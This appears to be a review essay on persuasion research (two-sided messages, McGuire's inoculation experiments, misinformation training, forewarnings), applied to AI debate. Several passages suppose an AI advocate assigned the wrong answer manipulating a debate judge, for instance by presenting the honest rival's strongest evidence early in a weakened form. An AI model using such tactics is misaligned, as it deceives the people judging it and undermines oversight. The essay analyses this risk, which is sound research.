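*The impact of refutation on credibility*, an experiment with 853 Flemish teenagers, tested Allen's idea that discounting depends on the issue. When everybody knows that a subject has good and bad sides, a speaker who mentions both may get no credit for honesty, because people expect it. When most people see a subject as plainly bad, admitting that it has a good side looks voluntary. The researchers used marijuana as the first kind of subject and binge drinking as the second. Each teenager read a warning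 that included an argument in favour of the behaviour, with or without a rebuttal, in factual or emotional language.

Refutation raised credibility only for some combinations of topic and argument type. With factual arguments about binge drinking, the source's credibility was rated 5.43 out of 7 when it answered the objection and 4.83 when it didn't. With emotional arguments about binge drinking, refutation made no reliable difference. For marijuana, a rebuttal made the emotional message more credible but not its source, and it made little difference to the factual message.

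The researchers had predicted this pattern, which counts in its favour. But they tested only one issue of each kind, and marijuana was a weak example of a subject with two sides. On a scale where 1 was very negative and 4 was the midpoint, the teenagers rated it 2.53, not far above binge drinking at 1.93. Credibility was also barely correlated with the teenagers' intention to drink or smoke (−.07).

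Xu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of arguments and trust statistically. In their data, the advantage of the refutational correction was mediated by how persuasive people found the message, while the advantage of the health authority was mediated by how credible they found the source. This fits an account based on arguments better than one based on discounting. But the two ratings had a correlation of .85, so participants hardly distinguished between them. Rating a set of arguments as convincing is also nearly the same as reporting the outcome. Weston's experiment is clearer evidence that rebuttals can persuade without any gain in trust.

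The two explanations imply different results when there is a second speaker. If one-sided messages did worse in the pooled studies because audiences discounted them, they should lose that disadvantage when audiences know a rival will speak. If refutation works because it removes doubts, it could still help against a rival, but only while it holds up against the rival's reply.

An average advantage is also less reassuring in that setting, because a rival can look for the one answer in four that does more harm than good. Researchers have not yet tested whether the advantage of refutation carries over to arguments between separate speakers, according to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, a paper on how audiences judge speakers who restate an opponent's view fairly or unfairly.

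## A two-sided programme followed by the opposite case: Lumsdaine and Janis, 1953

After the war Hovland returned to Yale and set up a research programme on persuasion, funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Several wartime colleagues joined him, including Arthur Lumsdaine and the psychologist Irving Janis. Lumsdaine and Janis took up a question that the Army had left no time to study. If a one-sided and a two-sided message have persuaded people equally well, what happens when those people hear someone else argue the opposite? They published their answer in 1953 as *Resistance to "Counterpropaganda" Produced by One-Sided and Two-Sided "Propaganda" Presentations*.

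### Two programmes about the Soviet bomb

The participants were pupils in school classes, and the topic was again a forecast. A recorded radio programme argued that Russia was at least five years away from making atomic bombs in large numbers. Severin and Tankard (1979) list the arguments in *Communication Theories*. The one-sided version claimed that the Russians lacked some crucial secrets, that their spies were not getting results, and that they did not have enough industry. The two-sided version also briefly mentioned three points against the forecast: Russia had uranium mines in Siberia, it had many top scientists, and its industry had grown since the war.

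The pupils had filled in a questionnaire several weeks earlier. A week after the programme, half of each group heard another recording, in which a different speaker argued that Russia had probably developed the bomb already. This speaker expanded on the objections that the two-sided programme had mentioned and added some new ones. The other half heard no reply. All the pupils then estimated again how long it would be before the Russians were "really producing large numbers of atomic bombs".

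Severin and Tankard call this a realistic issue for the early 1950s. But the opposing speaker's claim that the Soviet Union "probably" had a bomb fits an earlier date better, because President Truman announced in September 1949 that it had tested one.

The table gives the net percentage of pupils who moved towards the first speaker's forecast.

| First programme | No reply | Opposing programme a week later | Lost to the reply |
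|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64 | 2 | 62 |
| Two-sided | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| Advantage of two-sided | 5 | 59 | |

When pupils heard no reply, the two versions were about equally effective, as they had been in the Army experiment. The pupils gave their final estimates at least a week after the first programme, so the effects of both versions had lasted reasonably well. When pupils also heard the opposing speaker, the one-sided programme lost almost all of its effect, while the two-sided programme kept nearly nine tenths.

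These figures show the net change in opinion since the first questionnaire, not the share of pupils who held each opinion. The 2 per cent means that about as many pupils had moved away from the forecast as towards it. Many may have ended up with the opinion they started with, or large numbers may have moved in both directions.

### How far to trust a gap of 59 points

Chance differences among individual pupils are unlikely to explain the gap after a reply. Even with only 25 pupils in each group, and answers as scattered as these net figures allow, sampling error would seldom produce a gap of more than about 50 points. The five-point advantage without a reply is best read as a tie, because it would take more than 700 pupils in each group to distinguish a gap that small from zero.

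A bigger problem, as with the Army's platoons, is that pupils in the same class may have influenced each other. Three of the four results lie between 61 and 69 per cent, so the whole finding depends on the fourth result of 2 per cent. If each class was assigned as a group to hear or not hear the opposing programme, a persuasive teacher or one outspoken sceptic could have changed many answers at once.

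Cohen (1964), in *The Communication*, reports a related objection from Leon Festinger, a psychologist who studied how groups influence their members. Presenting both sides makes a subject sound controversial, which may have led pupils to discuss it during the week before the reply. Those who had talked it over might then have kept their opinion because their friends shared it. If so, the two-sided programme still caused the resistance, but by prompting conversation, and it would not protect someone who listened alone and heard the reply straight afterwards.

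The result is also very large. If the net figures were simple shares of people persuaded, a gap of 59 points would correspond to an *r* of about .64, whereas the range that O'Keefe and Hoeken's reanalysis implies for a new comparison of one-sided and two-sided messages stops at .27. The two figures don't conflict, because those comparisons mostly had no opposing speaker. But very large effects from single experiments usually shrink when others repeat the work, so the direction of this result deserves more confidence than its size.

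### Why the objections might have done less damage the second time

Lumsdaine and Janis attributed the difference to how the pupils had reached their conclusion. Those who heard the two-sided programme had accepted the forecast after hearing about the uranium mines and the scientists, so they had a ready reason to discount these points when the opposing speaker raised them. Pupils who heard the one-sided programme had reached the same conclusion without considering these points, and now had to reconsider it. Lumsdaine and Janis described the better-prepared pupils as "inoculated", a comparison with vaccination that William McGuire later developed into a theory.

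A Station Road resident who supports the bus lane after hearing about the loss of sixty parking spaces has already decided that the lane is worth it. The shopkeeper's speech gives her no reason to reconsider unless he can show that the loss is worse than she thought. Her neighbour, who heard only about the buses, has never weighed them against the parking.

The account is plausible, but the experiment compared two programmes that differed in several ways. Familiarity alone may have protected the pupils, since an argument may have less force on a second hearing even if the listener never weighed it the first time. If so, a list of objections read out by someone with no opinion about Russia would have worked just as well.

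Or the first speaker may have partly answered the objections. Severin and Tankard say only that the objections were included briefly, but mentioning Siberian uranium while arguing that there would be a delay at least hints that uranium is not enough. Cohen noted that further experiments would have to consider how a speaker introduces the opposing arguments, what kind of arguments they are, and how far the speaker explicitly refutes them.

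The two-sided programme also told pupils that there was a dispute, which may have made them less impressed by an opponent, whatever the opponent said. The reply mixed objections that the two-sided programme had mentioned with new ones, so it could in principle test this. If pupils resisted only the objections they had already heard, that would suggest weighing or familiarity. If they resisted the new ones as well, that would suggest a general wariness. But a single estimate of when the bombs would be produced can't show which objections a pupil resisted.

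The two-sided programme may even have protected nobody, while the one-sided programme made pupils easier for the opponent to persuade. Pupils who learned about the uranium from an opponent may have concluded that the first speaker had hidden it from them, and so rejected the speaker's forecast. Testing this would require a group that heard only the opposing programme, which the four published results do not include. If that programme alone moved opinion by about 62 points, the one-sided version had simply offered no defence against it. If it moved opinion much less, part of the one-sided group's shift was a reaction to the first speaker's omission.

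Both explanations lead to the same advice for a first speaker, except about objections the opponent is unlikely to find. If two-sided messages work because they keep the speaker from looking evasive, the speaker can safely leave such an objection out, but if they work by giving the audience practice in weighing objections, even an obscure one might be worth raising.

### When it pays to bring up an objection

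In their 1953 book *Communication and Persuasion*, Hovland, Janis and Harold Kelley drew a rule from these results and the Army's. As Cohen reports it, a two-sided message works better in the long run than a one-sided message if the audience will hear the other side later, whatever its initial opinion, or if the audience initially disagrees with the speaker. It works less well if the audience already agrees and won't hear the other side later.

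Some parts of this rule have better support than others. The advice about friendly audiences comes from the Army's subgroup results, which O'Keefe's larger review did not confirm. The advice about audiences that will hear an opponent comes from a difference between groups that the experimenters created themselves, and most studies in the meta-analyses did not test that situation. The pooled averages may therefore be a poor guide for a speaker who expects a reply. By Severin and Tankard's description, the two-sided programme was closer to the nonrefutational type, yet it was no less persuasive than the one-sided programme at first and far more persuasive after the reply.

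By a rough calculation, raising objections is worthwhile when the probability of a reply is greater than *c*/(*c* + *g*), where *c* is what the speaker loses by raising them if nobody replies and *g* is what she gains if somebody does. O'Keefe's average for nonrefutational messages, an *r* of −.05, amounts to a loss of about five percentage points when half the audience agrees. With a gain of 59 points, the threshold is 5/64, so a one-in-twelve chance of a reply would be enough. If the true gain is only 10 points, the threshold rises to one in three. When an advocate knows that a rival will speak, the probability of a reply exceeds both thresholds.

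The same sum applies to each objection separately. What matters then is the chance that the rival will raise this particular one. Cohen describes work by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetsky (1955), who found that facts in support of the other side weakened a message when the audience did not know them, and that leaving out well-known facts weakened it as well. The councillor should therefore deal with the parking, which every shopkeeper on the street will mention. If she has found an obscure drainage problem that nobody else is likely to notice, raising it may only lose her votes. (Whether she ought to keep it to herself is a different question.)

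### What the second speaker does

Lumsdaine and Janis varied only the first speaker's message, and everyone who heard a reply heard the same one. Chester Insko's follow-up, *One-Sided Versus Two-Sided Communications and Countercommunications* (1962), used a courtroom-style case and varied both messages, so that either speaker might ignore or acknowledge the other side. This is closer to a contest between advocates, because the one who replies can also concede points. A shopkeeper who grants that the buses are slow, and then argues that the lane won't speed them up, gives residents less reason to think he is hiding something and also addresses the point on which the councillor had the stronger case.

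In Weston's civil defence experiment, rebuttals helped the later message only against arguments that the students had already met. A second speaker can more easily choose which arguments to rebut, because the first speaker, who had to guess what was coming, has just shown which arguments the audience knows.

In the one-sided row of the table, the audience heard one speaker and then another make opposite cases, and as a whole it ended up about where it had begun. If two AI advocates both ignore the other side, their arguments may likewise cancel out and leave the judge with the opinion he started with. An advocate who deals with the rival's best objections before the rival speaks has a chance of doing better. This choice should matter most when there is a rival. In the 1953 figures, whether the first message was one-sided or two-sided made a difference of five points without an opponent and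 59 with one.

Two features of the experiment limit how far this applies to AI debate. The first speaker had no second turn, so any objection the first programme left out was never answered. An advocate who can speak again may do as well by waiting for the rival to raise an objection and then answering it. The pupils also had a week between the programmes to forget the first speaker's reasons, whereas a judge in an AI debate typically has both cases in front of him.

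Resistance to a speaker also doesn't show that the speaker is wrong. The opposing speaker told the pupils that Russia had probably developed the bomb, and by the end of August 1949 it had tested one. The pupils who resisted best were resisting a speaker who was right about the bomb, or soon would be, even if the forecast about large numbers was easier to defend. An AI advocate assigned the wrong answer could prepare a judge in the same way, by presenting the honest rival's best evidence early and in its weakest form.

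## McGuire's experiments on defending a belief before it is attacked

Lumsdaine and Janis could not tell which part of their two-sided programme had protected the pupils, because it combined reasons for the forecast with objections to it. In experiments in the early 1960s, William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues tested the parts separately. They gave some people only support for a belief, others only answers to objections, and others both, and then attacked the belief.

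McGuire modelled his procedure on vaccination. A vaccine contains a form of the virus too weak to cause the illness but strong enough to make the body prepare for it. Similarly, the experimenter chooses a belief that people already hold, shows them weak forms of arguments against it, and refutes those arguments. After a delay, the experimenter presents a full-strength attack and measures how strongly people still hold the belief. One comparison group reads the attack without preparation, and another reads nothing. The difference in belief between these two groups is the loss that a defence could have prevented.

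### Health beliefs that nobody had questioned

To follow the medical analogy, McGuire wanted people who had never heard their beliefs attacked. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he argued that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them, which leaves them confident but unable to cope when they have to listen to one. This should apply most to cultural truisms, beliefs so widely shared that hardly anyone has heard them attacked. He found some in health advice, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal or have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis early. Vinson's thesis *Resistance to Persuasion* (1978), which reviews these experiments, reports that at least three quarters of the students McGuire tested gave such statements the maximum score on a 15-point scale.

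A supportive defence gave only reasons for the belief, like a one-sided message. For the claim that everyone should see a doctor once a year, the reasons might be that check-ups catch illnesses early and help prevent epidemics. A refutational defence mentioned objections, for example that yearly visits would swamp the medical services, and answered them in detail. It gave no separate reasons for the belief, so it was narrower than the refutational message about the bus lane, which also included the councillor's own reasons.

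McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis compared the two defences in 1961. The attack came two days after the defence. Some students read an essay, while others wrote one, with or without an outline. The table uses Vinson's figures and averages the two versions of each task. On the rating scale, 13 to 15 meant "definitely true", 7 to 9 "uncertain" and 1 to 3 "definitely false".

| Preparation | Mean belief after the attack |
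|---|---|
| None | 6.64 |
| Wrote a supportive essay | 7.24 |
| Read a supportive essay | 7.55 |
| Wrote refutations | 9.33 |
| Read refutations | 11.32 |

Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.62, so a single attack lowered the unprepared students' average by six points and left them unsure of something most students took for granted. Supportive essays prevented about an eighth of that drop. Refutations prevented a little over three quarters of it when students read them, but less than half when students had to write their own.

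Measuring belief straight after the defence would have given the opposite ranking. Students who had only prepared a supportive defence averaged about 14.3, compared with 13.9 for those who had prepared refutations. The supportive essays made the belief look stronger without making it much more resistant to attack, which McGuire called the "paper tiger" effect.

### Attacks that use new arguments

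In this experiment, the attack used the same objections that the refutational defence had answered. The students may simply have learned the answers, which would help a speaker only if she could guess what her opponent would say. A vaccine against one disease doesn't usually protect against another, so on a strict reading of the analogy, the defence shouldn't protect a belief against new objections.

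Papageorgis and McGuire tested this in another 1961 experiment, with a week between defence and attack. By Vinson's account, belief averaged 13.23 without an attack and 5.73 after an attack on unprepared students. Students who had read refutations of objections not used in the attack averaged 8.70, so the defence prevented about 40 per cent of the drop in belief. Refuting the arguments that were used in the attack was not significantly more effective.

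McGuire's other 1961 experiment, published in the journal *Sociometry*, had a less encouraging result. He told 168 students that they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking for choosing senior government staff. They had five minutes to read each message of about 600 words and underline the most important clause in each paragraph. Each student took part in four conditions, one for each of four health beliefs. The experiment lasted two hours. In half of the combinations of defence and attack, the attack came first, so that McGuire could compare protecting a belief with repairing it.

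Students who read nothing about a belief rated it 12.44 on average, and those who read only the attack rated it 9.94. The table gives the means for the four kinds of defence.

| Defence | No attack | Attack used refuted objections, defence first | Attack used refuted objections, attack first | Attack used new objections, defence first | Attack used new objections, attack first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
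| Supportive only | 13.48 | – | – | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutational only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 12.31 | 9.96 | 9.62 |
| Supportive, then refutational | 12.40 | 11.68 | 12.18 | 11.30 | 11.81 |
| Refutational, then supportive | 12.85 | 11.35 | 12.20 | 11.19 | 11.50 |

Refutations alone prevented about nine tenths of the damage when the attack used the objections they had answered, and none of it when the attack used new ones. Supportive essays alone made no significant difference. But reading both kinds of defence prevented between half and three quarters of the damage from new objections. McGuire took this as an answer to the question that Lumsdaine and Janis had left open. On his reading, the supporting arguments in a two-sided message add a good deal, but only if the opponent raises objections that the speaker has not already refuted.

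The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Students who read refutations and then an attack held the belief more strongly (12.16) than those who read only the refutations (11.30). The theory doesn't predict this, and it is probably chance, since some cells had as few as 24 students. McGuire had also expected the order of the messages to matter, but it made no reliable difference.

The two experiments gave different results for new objections, and McGuire thought the reason was time. Students who learn that a truism has critics may start looking for reasons to believe it, but they have never had to defend it and need a few days to find some. In the two-hour experiment they had no time to do this, so they lacked reasons unless a supportive essay gave them some. McGuire tested this explanation in 1962 by varying the delay before the attack. According to Vinson, refutations protected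 people against new objections better after two days than immediately, while protection against the refuted objections had faded significantly by the end of a week. McGuire had predicted the first result, which is hard to explain if students only remember the answers they have read.

### Feeling threatened and having an answer

McGuire's explanation has two parts, threat and refutation. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *New Directions for Inoculation Theory and Affect Research*, define threat as recognising that one's position is vulnerable to change, which is supposed to motivate people to strengthen it. Refutation gives people answers to objections and shows them how to defend the belief. A refutational defence contains both because it mentions an objection, which reveals the weakness, and then answers it.

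To separate the effect of the threat from that of the answers, McGuire and Papageorgis told some students in a 1962 experiment that an attack was coming, without giving them any extra answers to it. Belief after the attack averaged 11.67 with this warning and 10.93 without it, and the whole benefit came from students who had a supportive defence. Those with a refutational defence already knew that their belief had critics, so they learned little from the warning. In 1965 Anderson and McGuire did the reverse and reassured students about their beliefs beforehand, which made supportive defences less effective but not refutational ones. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) describes a 1998 review of 12 studies, which found that a warning can work without any defence at all.

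These experiments support the idea that complacency is part of the problem. In another of McGuire's studies, a stronger threat produced more resistance, but so did stronger reassurance, which doesn't easily fit this idea. McGuire suggested that reassurance helps if it comes after the threat has made people pay attention. That may be right, but he proposed it after seeing the result.

When the attack repeated earlier objections, students who had written their own refutations resisted it less well than those who had only read some. This is some evidence that a good answer from someone else helped more than practice in arguing. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, notes that about half of those who wrote without an outline came up with one defensive argument or none. Writing worked better than reading when the attack used new objections,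 so the effort of writing refutations may help people prepare for arguments that nobody has answered for them.

If threat makes people build up their own case, inoculated people should also have more arguments against an attack. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Albarracín and Karan, 2022) classifies inoculation as a form of counterarguing. Papageorgis and McGuire asked their students to write down arguments against the attack, and those who had read refutations wrote slightly more, but chance could easily explain the difference. Judges also rated these students' arguments only slightly better, at 3.19 out of 5 against 3.01. The judges were high school teachers with no training in assessing arguments, so their ratings were a weak test.

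The difference was clearer when the same students rated how believable the attacking arguments were. Unprepared students gave them 53.7 out of 70, and students who had read refutations of those arguments gave them 45.2. Students who had read refutations of other arguments were about as sceptical. They may have become better at seeing what was wrong with an argument, or concluded that critics of toothbrushing are generally not worth listening to. Papageorgis and McGuire asked only about the attack's arguments against the truisms, so their results can't show which explanation is right. Sixty years later, misinformation researchers were debating much the same question.

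### Disputed beliefs

McGuire tested truisms, beliefs that people rarely have to defend, such as the value of toothbrushing. He doubted that his results would apply to controversial beliefs, because people who hold those already know that others disagree and don't need to learn it from a refutation. They should be more interested in supporting arguments, and they might even avoid refutations, which remind them how strong the other side is. Supportive defences should therefore work better for controversial beliefs than they did for truisms, and refutational defences should have less of an advantage.

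McGuire's truisms were also probably not as unchallenged as he assumed. Foster gave second-year psychology students five minutes to write arguments against various statements, and they produced about as many against truisms as against ordinary opinions. Ten years later, Vinson found that students gave the toothbrushing statement the maximum score on only a quarter of the scales he collected. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues tested the original statements on 56 Dutch students in *Sixty Years Later* (2023), and no statement averaged as high as 12.

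Pryor and Steinfatt (1978) chose beliefs that people held with different degrees of confidence and attacked them either immediately or a week after the defence. According to Vinson, supportive essays and both kinds of refutational defence gave the most popular beliefs complete protection. Supportive essays also worked for beliefs that people thought were only probably true. This fits McGuire's expectation that such essays can work once people know that a belief has critics. But when people were close to neutral, supportive essays failed, and only refutations of the objections used in the attack still worked after a week. Pryor and Steinfatt also thought McGuire had read too much into his analogy with vaccination. They argued that someone who has had chickenpox can still benefit from a measles vaccine, so the objection has to be new to the listener, but the belief may have been attacked before.

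In *Resistance to Persuasion* (1973), Szybillo and Heslin reported a marketing experiment on a controversial issue. Every defence gave some protection, and refutation gave more than direct support. Supportive messages therefore seem to protect beliefs on disputed questions better than McGuire's early results suggest, though they don't generally work better than refutation.

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 comparisons in a 2010 meta-analysis. People who had read an inoculation message resisted attacks better than people who had read nothing, and somewhat better than people who had read a supportive message. Fransen and colleagues give these effects as *f* = .21 and *f* = .11, which correspond to an *r* of about .21 and .11 for two equal groups. The advantage over no treatment is much larger than O'Keefe's average of .08 for refutational over one-sided messages, but most of his comparisons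 involved no attack. The advantage over supportive messages is a fairer comparison, and it is close to O'Keefe's average.

Several predictions about when inoculation works best did not hold up. In their meta-analysis, Banas and Rains found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened or cared more about the issue. McGuire had expected protection to grow and then fade, but it was about the same immediately and after a moderate delay, and seemed to decline after two weeks. Refuting the objections used in the attack worked no better than refuting different ones, so a speaker can use inoculation even if she can't predict her opponent's arguments. With 54 comparisons spread over many topics, the meta-analysis could have missed moderate differences of any of these kinds, but its results still count against treating threat as the established cause.

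The pooled effects may also include persuasion by the inoculation message itself, as well as resistance to the attack. Many of the studies measured opinions only after the attack. On a disputed topic, an inoculation message can win people over, leaving them with a higher score even if the attack lowers their score as much as anyone else's. McGuire mostly avoided this problem by using beliefs already near the top of the scale. His experiments are missing from the meta-analysis because he reported too few statistics.

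Fransen and colleagues, including Rains, therefore repeated the 1961 comparison and measured belief both before and after the attack. Their 679 Dutch students read about investing in education and about antibiotics, for which the researchers used McGuire's original texts on penicillin. The attack followed two to seven days later.

| Preparation | Before the attack | After the attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
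| None | 13.13 | 10.91 | 2.22 |
| Supportive | 13.38 | 10.97 | 2.40 |
| Refutational | 12.91 | 11.51 | 1.40 |

Inoculated students lost significantly less than either of the other groups, and the researchers call this a mostly successful replication. But they lost less partly because they started lower. After the attack, the inoculated students were only 0.60 points above the untreated ones and 0.54 above those who had read supportive essays. By final scores, the advantage over no treatment is an *r* of about .14, and refutation prevented about a quarter of the damage, compared with three fifths in 1961 when reading and writing are averaged.

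The result also varied by topic. Inoculation clearly beat no treatment for education but not for antibiotics, where the losses were 1.06 and 1.40 points, a gap that chance could explain. The antibiotics texts were sixty years old and may no longer have convinced anyone. Fransen and colleagues also excluded 188 students who rated either statement below 10, so even this experiment provides little evidence about undecided people.

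### Does training make people better judges or just more doubtful?

In most recent work on inoculation, researchers teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating or false dilemmas, instead of defending one belief. They hope that this will help with any topic. They use short videos and games such as *Bad News*, in which the player produces misinformation. In one field experiment, researchers showed 90-second training videos as YouTube ads to about 5.4 million users, at roughly five cents a view.

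The new training teaches people to spot unreliable messages, whereas the students in McGuire's experiments strengthened a particular belief. Fransen and colleagues regard these as different processes. Someone can recognise a message as manipulative and still be influenced by it.

Even as a test of spotting unreliable messages, the results are easy to misread. Suppose a reader sees equal numbers of true and false headlines. Before training, she rejects 70 per cent of the false ones and 30 per cent of the true ones. Afterwards, she rejects 80 per cent of the false ones. If she still rejects 30 per cent of the true ones, she has become a better judge, but if she now rejects 42 per cent, she has only become more willing to call headlines false. A researcher who looks only at the false headlines will see the same ten-point improvement in both cases.

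Signal detection theory separates the two. Let *H* be the share of false headlines that she rejects and *F* the share of true ones, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Her discrimination is *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). It starts at 1.05 and rises to 1.37 if she still rejects 30 per cent of the true headlines, but barely changes, to 1.04, if she rejects 42 per cent. Her response bias is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]. It starts at 0 and falls to −0.32 in the second case because she has become more inclined to reject headlines in general.

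A 2023 reanalysis of experiments with *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, found that players became more willing to call headlines false but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfander warns that training that makes people more sceptical of news in general might do harm, because they would trust true reports less as well as false ones.

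Stafford points out in *Helping people spot misinformation* that the 2023 reanalysis covered only eight studies. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*. They found that both games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell misinformation from reliable information, without making them more inclined to reject everything.

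This is the better evidence, since it has four times as many experiments and measures the two outcomes separately. However, one of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, is not a neutral outsider, since he helped develop *Bad News* and the Boston Review describes him as the most influential modern proponent of inoculation theory. Pfander has outlined a separate project that would pool the raw data on misinformation interventions and estimate discrimination and bias in the same way, which would be a useful check. Neither analysis tests whether a belief survives an attack, so a good result for the games doesn't show whether McGuire's students had learned to judge arguments or only to distrust one side.

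Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes teaching people about AI the same way. Students would meet small failures, such as an invented citation, and learn when to check an answer. Komissarov says the idea has not been tested empirically with AI. If such training only made people more doubtful, someone listening to two AI advocates would trust both less and be no better at choosing between them.

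### Protecting a wrong answer

McGuire's procedure does not require the belief to be true. After the *Sociometry* experiment, he told the students that he had prepared the messages "without any necessary regard for the evidence or expert opinion". One of his truisms, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, has since turned out to be poor advice, and health authorities long ago stopped recommending it. A student who had read the refutational defence of that truism would have been better able to resist correct criticism of it.

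If an AI advocate assigned the wrong answer speaks first and prepares a judge in this way, the judge may feel that the main evidence for the right answer is familiar and already answered by the time the rival presents it in full. An honest advocate can use the same method against a rival defending a wrong answer, and the two openings may look alike to the judge.

McGuire's results may not fully apply to AI debates, because his students already held the belief being defended. A judge in an AI debate may have no opinion, so the first advocate has to create one before defending it. In Lumsdaine and Janis's experiment with pupils, a single programme did both, at least when the reply came a week later. In a debate the rival usually answers within minutes, and in the two-hour experiment refutations alone gave no protection against new objections when the attack came that quickly. An advocate that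 also argued its own case would probably do better. A rival that was right would then gain most from evidence the first advocate had not mentioned.

McGuire's attack messages also could not mention the defence, because he gave the same messages to students who had read a defence and to students who hadn't. A rival advocate that has heard the opening can tell the judge that it left out the strongest part of the evidence, and quote the missing part. In the *Sociometry* experiment, a refutation that came after the attack preserved as much of the belief as one that came before it. If that holds for debates, a correct advocate that has another turn may be able to undo much of the attack's effect.

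## Telling people that someone will try to persuade them: from laboratory warnings to chatbot disclosures

In McGuire and Papageorgis's 1962 experiment, a warning that an attack was coming helped only students who had also read a supportive defence. Other psychologists have tested warnings without a defence. These forewarnings tell people, before a message, that someone will try to persuade them or which position that person will take, but give no arguments about the issue. In 2026, several research teams gave similar warnings to people who were about to use a chatbot.

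A rival advocate can also act as a forewarning. Once the residents of Station Road know that the shopkeeper will speak against the bus lane, they can hardly mistake the councillor's talk for neutral information. If knowing that the councillor is trying to persuade them is enough to make them resist him, part of a rival's effect doesn't depend on anything the rival says.

### Warnings of intent and warnings of position

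People who receive a warning of persuasive intent learn only that someone is about to try to change their minds, while those who receive a warning of topic and position learn what the speaker will argue. For example, residents who hear that a councillor will argue for a bus lane on Station Road can start thinking about parking before she begins. If they hear only that someone will try to persuade them, they know to be on guard but not what argument to expect.

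The two kinds of warning might therefore work differently. A warning of position lets people collect objections, which takes time, while a warning of intent might work at once through reactance, because people dislike being pushed whatever the subject. Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, gave people one of the two warnings, either ten minutes before a message or just before it.

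Wood and Quinn included this experiment in their 2003 meta-analyses. They measured effects in *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. For small effects, *d* is about twice the corresponding *r*. A negative *d* means warned people moved less towards the persuader, or moved away. Averaged over the two kinds of warning, Hass and Grady's result was −0.41 without a delay and −0.76 with one. Each figure comes from about 60 people, so chance could explain the difference between them.

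Across all the studies that measured opinions after the message, the kind of warning made little difference. The average effect was −0.45 when people learned only that someone would try to persuade them and −0.42 when they learned only the topic and position. If resistance came mainly from feeling pushed, warnings of intent should have reduced persuasion clearly more.

### What people think while they wait

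Petty and Cacioppo (1977) studied what happens between the warning and the message. They told students that a speaker would argue for something unwelcome that would affect them personally, such as a comprehensive exam for everyone in their final year. The students wrote down their thoughts while they waited for the speech, and they were already producing arguments against the proposal and in favour of their own view.

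The speech then backfired on the warned students, who ended up further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither a warning nor a speech. Wood and Quinn calculated the difference as 0.74 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.75 in the second. The second experiment also included students who were not warned but wrote down their thoughts about the topic, and they resisted about as well as the warned students. This suggests that a warning works by getting people to think about the issue, and that anything else that does so might work too.

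But Petty and Cacioppo had asked their students to write, and people who only hear a warning may not think about the subject at all. Wood and Quinn compared studies that gave people more or less reason or opportunity to think. The table gives the average *d*, with the number of studies in brackets. Positive values are shifts towards the persuader's position.

| Studies | Opinion measured before the message | Opinion measured after the message |
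|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.37 (20) | −0.38 (17) |
| Topic with immediate personal consequences | −0.31 (3) | −0.92 (6) |
| Topic without them | 0.07 (3) | −0.01 (6) |
| People listed their thoughts after the warning | −0.02 (4) | −0.64 (3) |
| Another task distracted them after the warning | 0.60 (2) | 0.20 (3) |

The results measured after the message fit Petty and Cacioppo's account. Warnings produced strong resistance when the topic would affect people soon, such as a new exam starting that year rather than several years later. They had no reliable effect when people had to do another task before the message. Extra time increased resistance in the three studies that varied it directly, all on topics that mattered to participants. The −0.92 estimate is less secure than it looks, because two small experiments by one team contributed effects stronger than −2.

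The average of −0.38 corresponds to an *r* of about .19. If half of all listeners end up agreeing with the speaker, 59 per cent agree without a warning and 41 per cent with one. The effect is more than twice the average advantage of refutational over one-sided messages, and a warning takes only a sentence. But the results vary a lot. Wood and Quinn's figures imply a prediction interval of roughly −1.2 to 0.3, so in about one new study in eight a warning would have no effect or would help the persuader.

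Most warned audiences still moved towards the persuader. In seven studies, people who received both a warning and a message ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the persuader's view than people who received neither. A warning typically reduces persuasion by 0.38 standard deviations, so the message alone would have moved people by about 0.59, and the warning removed about two thirds of that effect. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from partly different studies.

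### Agreeing before the message arrives

Before hearing any arguments, however, people who expected someone to argue against their opinion moved towards that person's position by an average of 0.37 standard deviations.

McGuire and Susan Millman suggested in 1965 that people do this to protect their self-esteem. Someone who expects to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by changing their view beforehand, so that the speaker doesn't appear to have changed it. Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed instead that people move to the middle of the scale because a moderate view looks open-minded and is easy to defend in a discussion.

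Most of the evidence favours the self-esteem explanation. Opinions shifted by 0.71 when people expected to hear from an expert and by about zero when they expected someone like themselves. The shift was also larger when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. When the experimenter said the message was cancelled, opinions returned to about where they had started. Cooper and Jones reached the same conclusion in *Self-esteem and consistency as determinants of anticipatory opinion change* (1970). They showed that earlier evidence for another explanation, that people were keeping their beliefs consistent, was an artefact of the experimental procedure.

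Wood and Quinn also argued that people need to know only the topic to move to the middle, but must know the speaker's position to agree with it. Warnings that gave only the topic had no significant effect. But this result comes from three small studies, and its confidence interval (−0.25 to 0.46) includes the overall average, so it does little to show which explanation is right. Cialdini's account also had support in one setting. In two studies where people expected to discuss a minor issue with someone who disagreed, they moved by 0.87, compared with 0.29 when they expected to answer in private.

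The timing of a questionnaire can therefore reverse an experiment's result. A judge who hears that a very capable AI system is about to argue for an answer might lean towards that answer before reading anything. If two equally impressive advocates argue for opposite sides, the two effects should roughly cancel, although none of these studies tested this.

### Telling people what a chatbot is for

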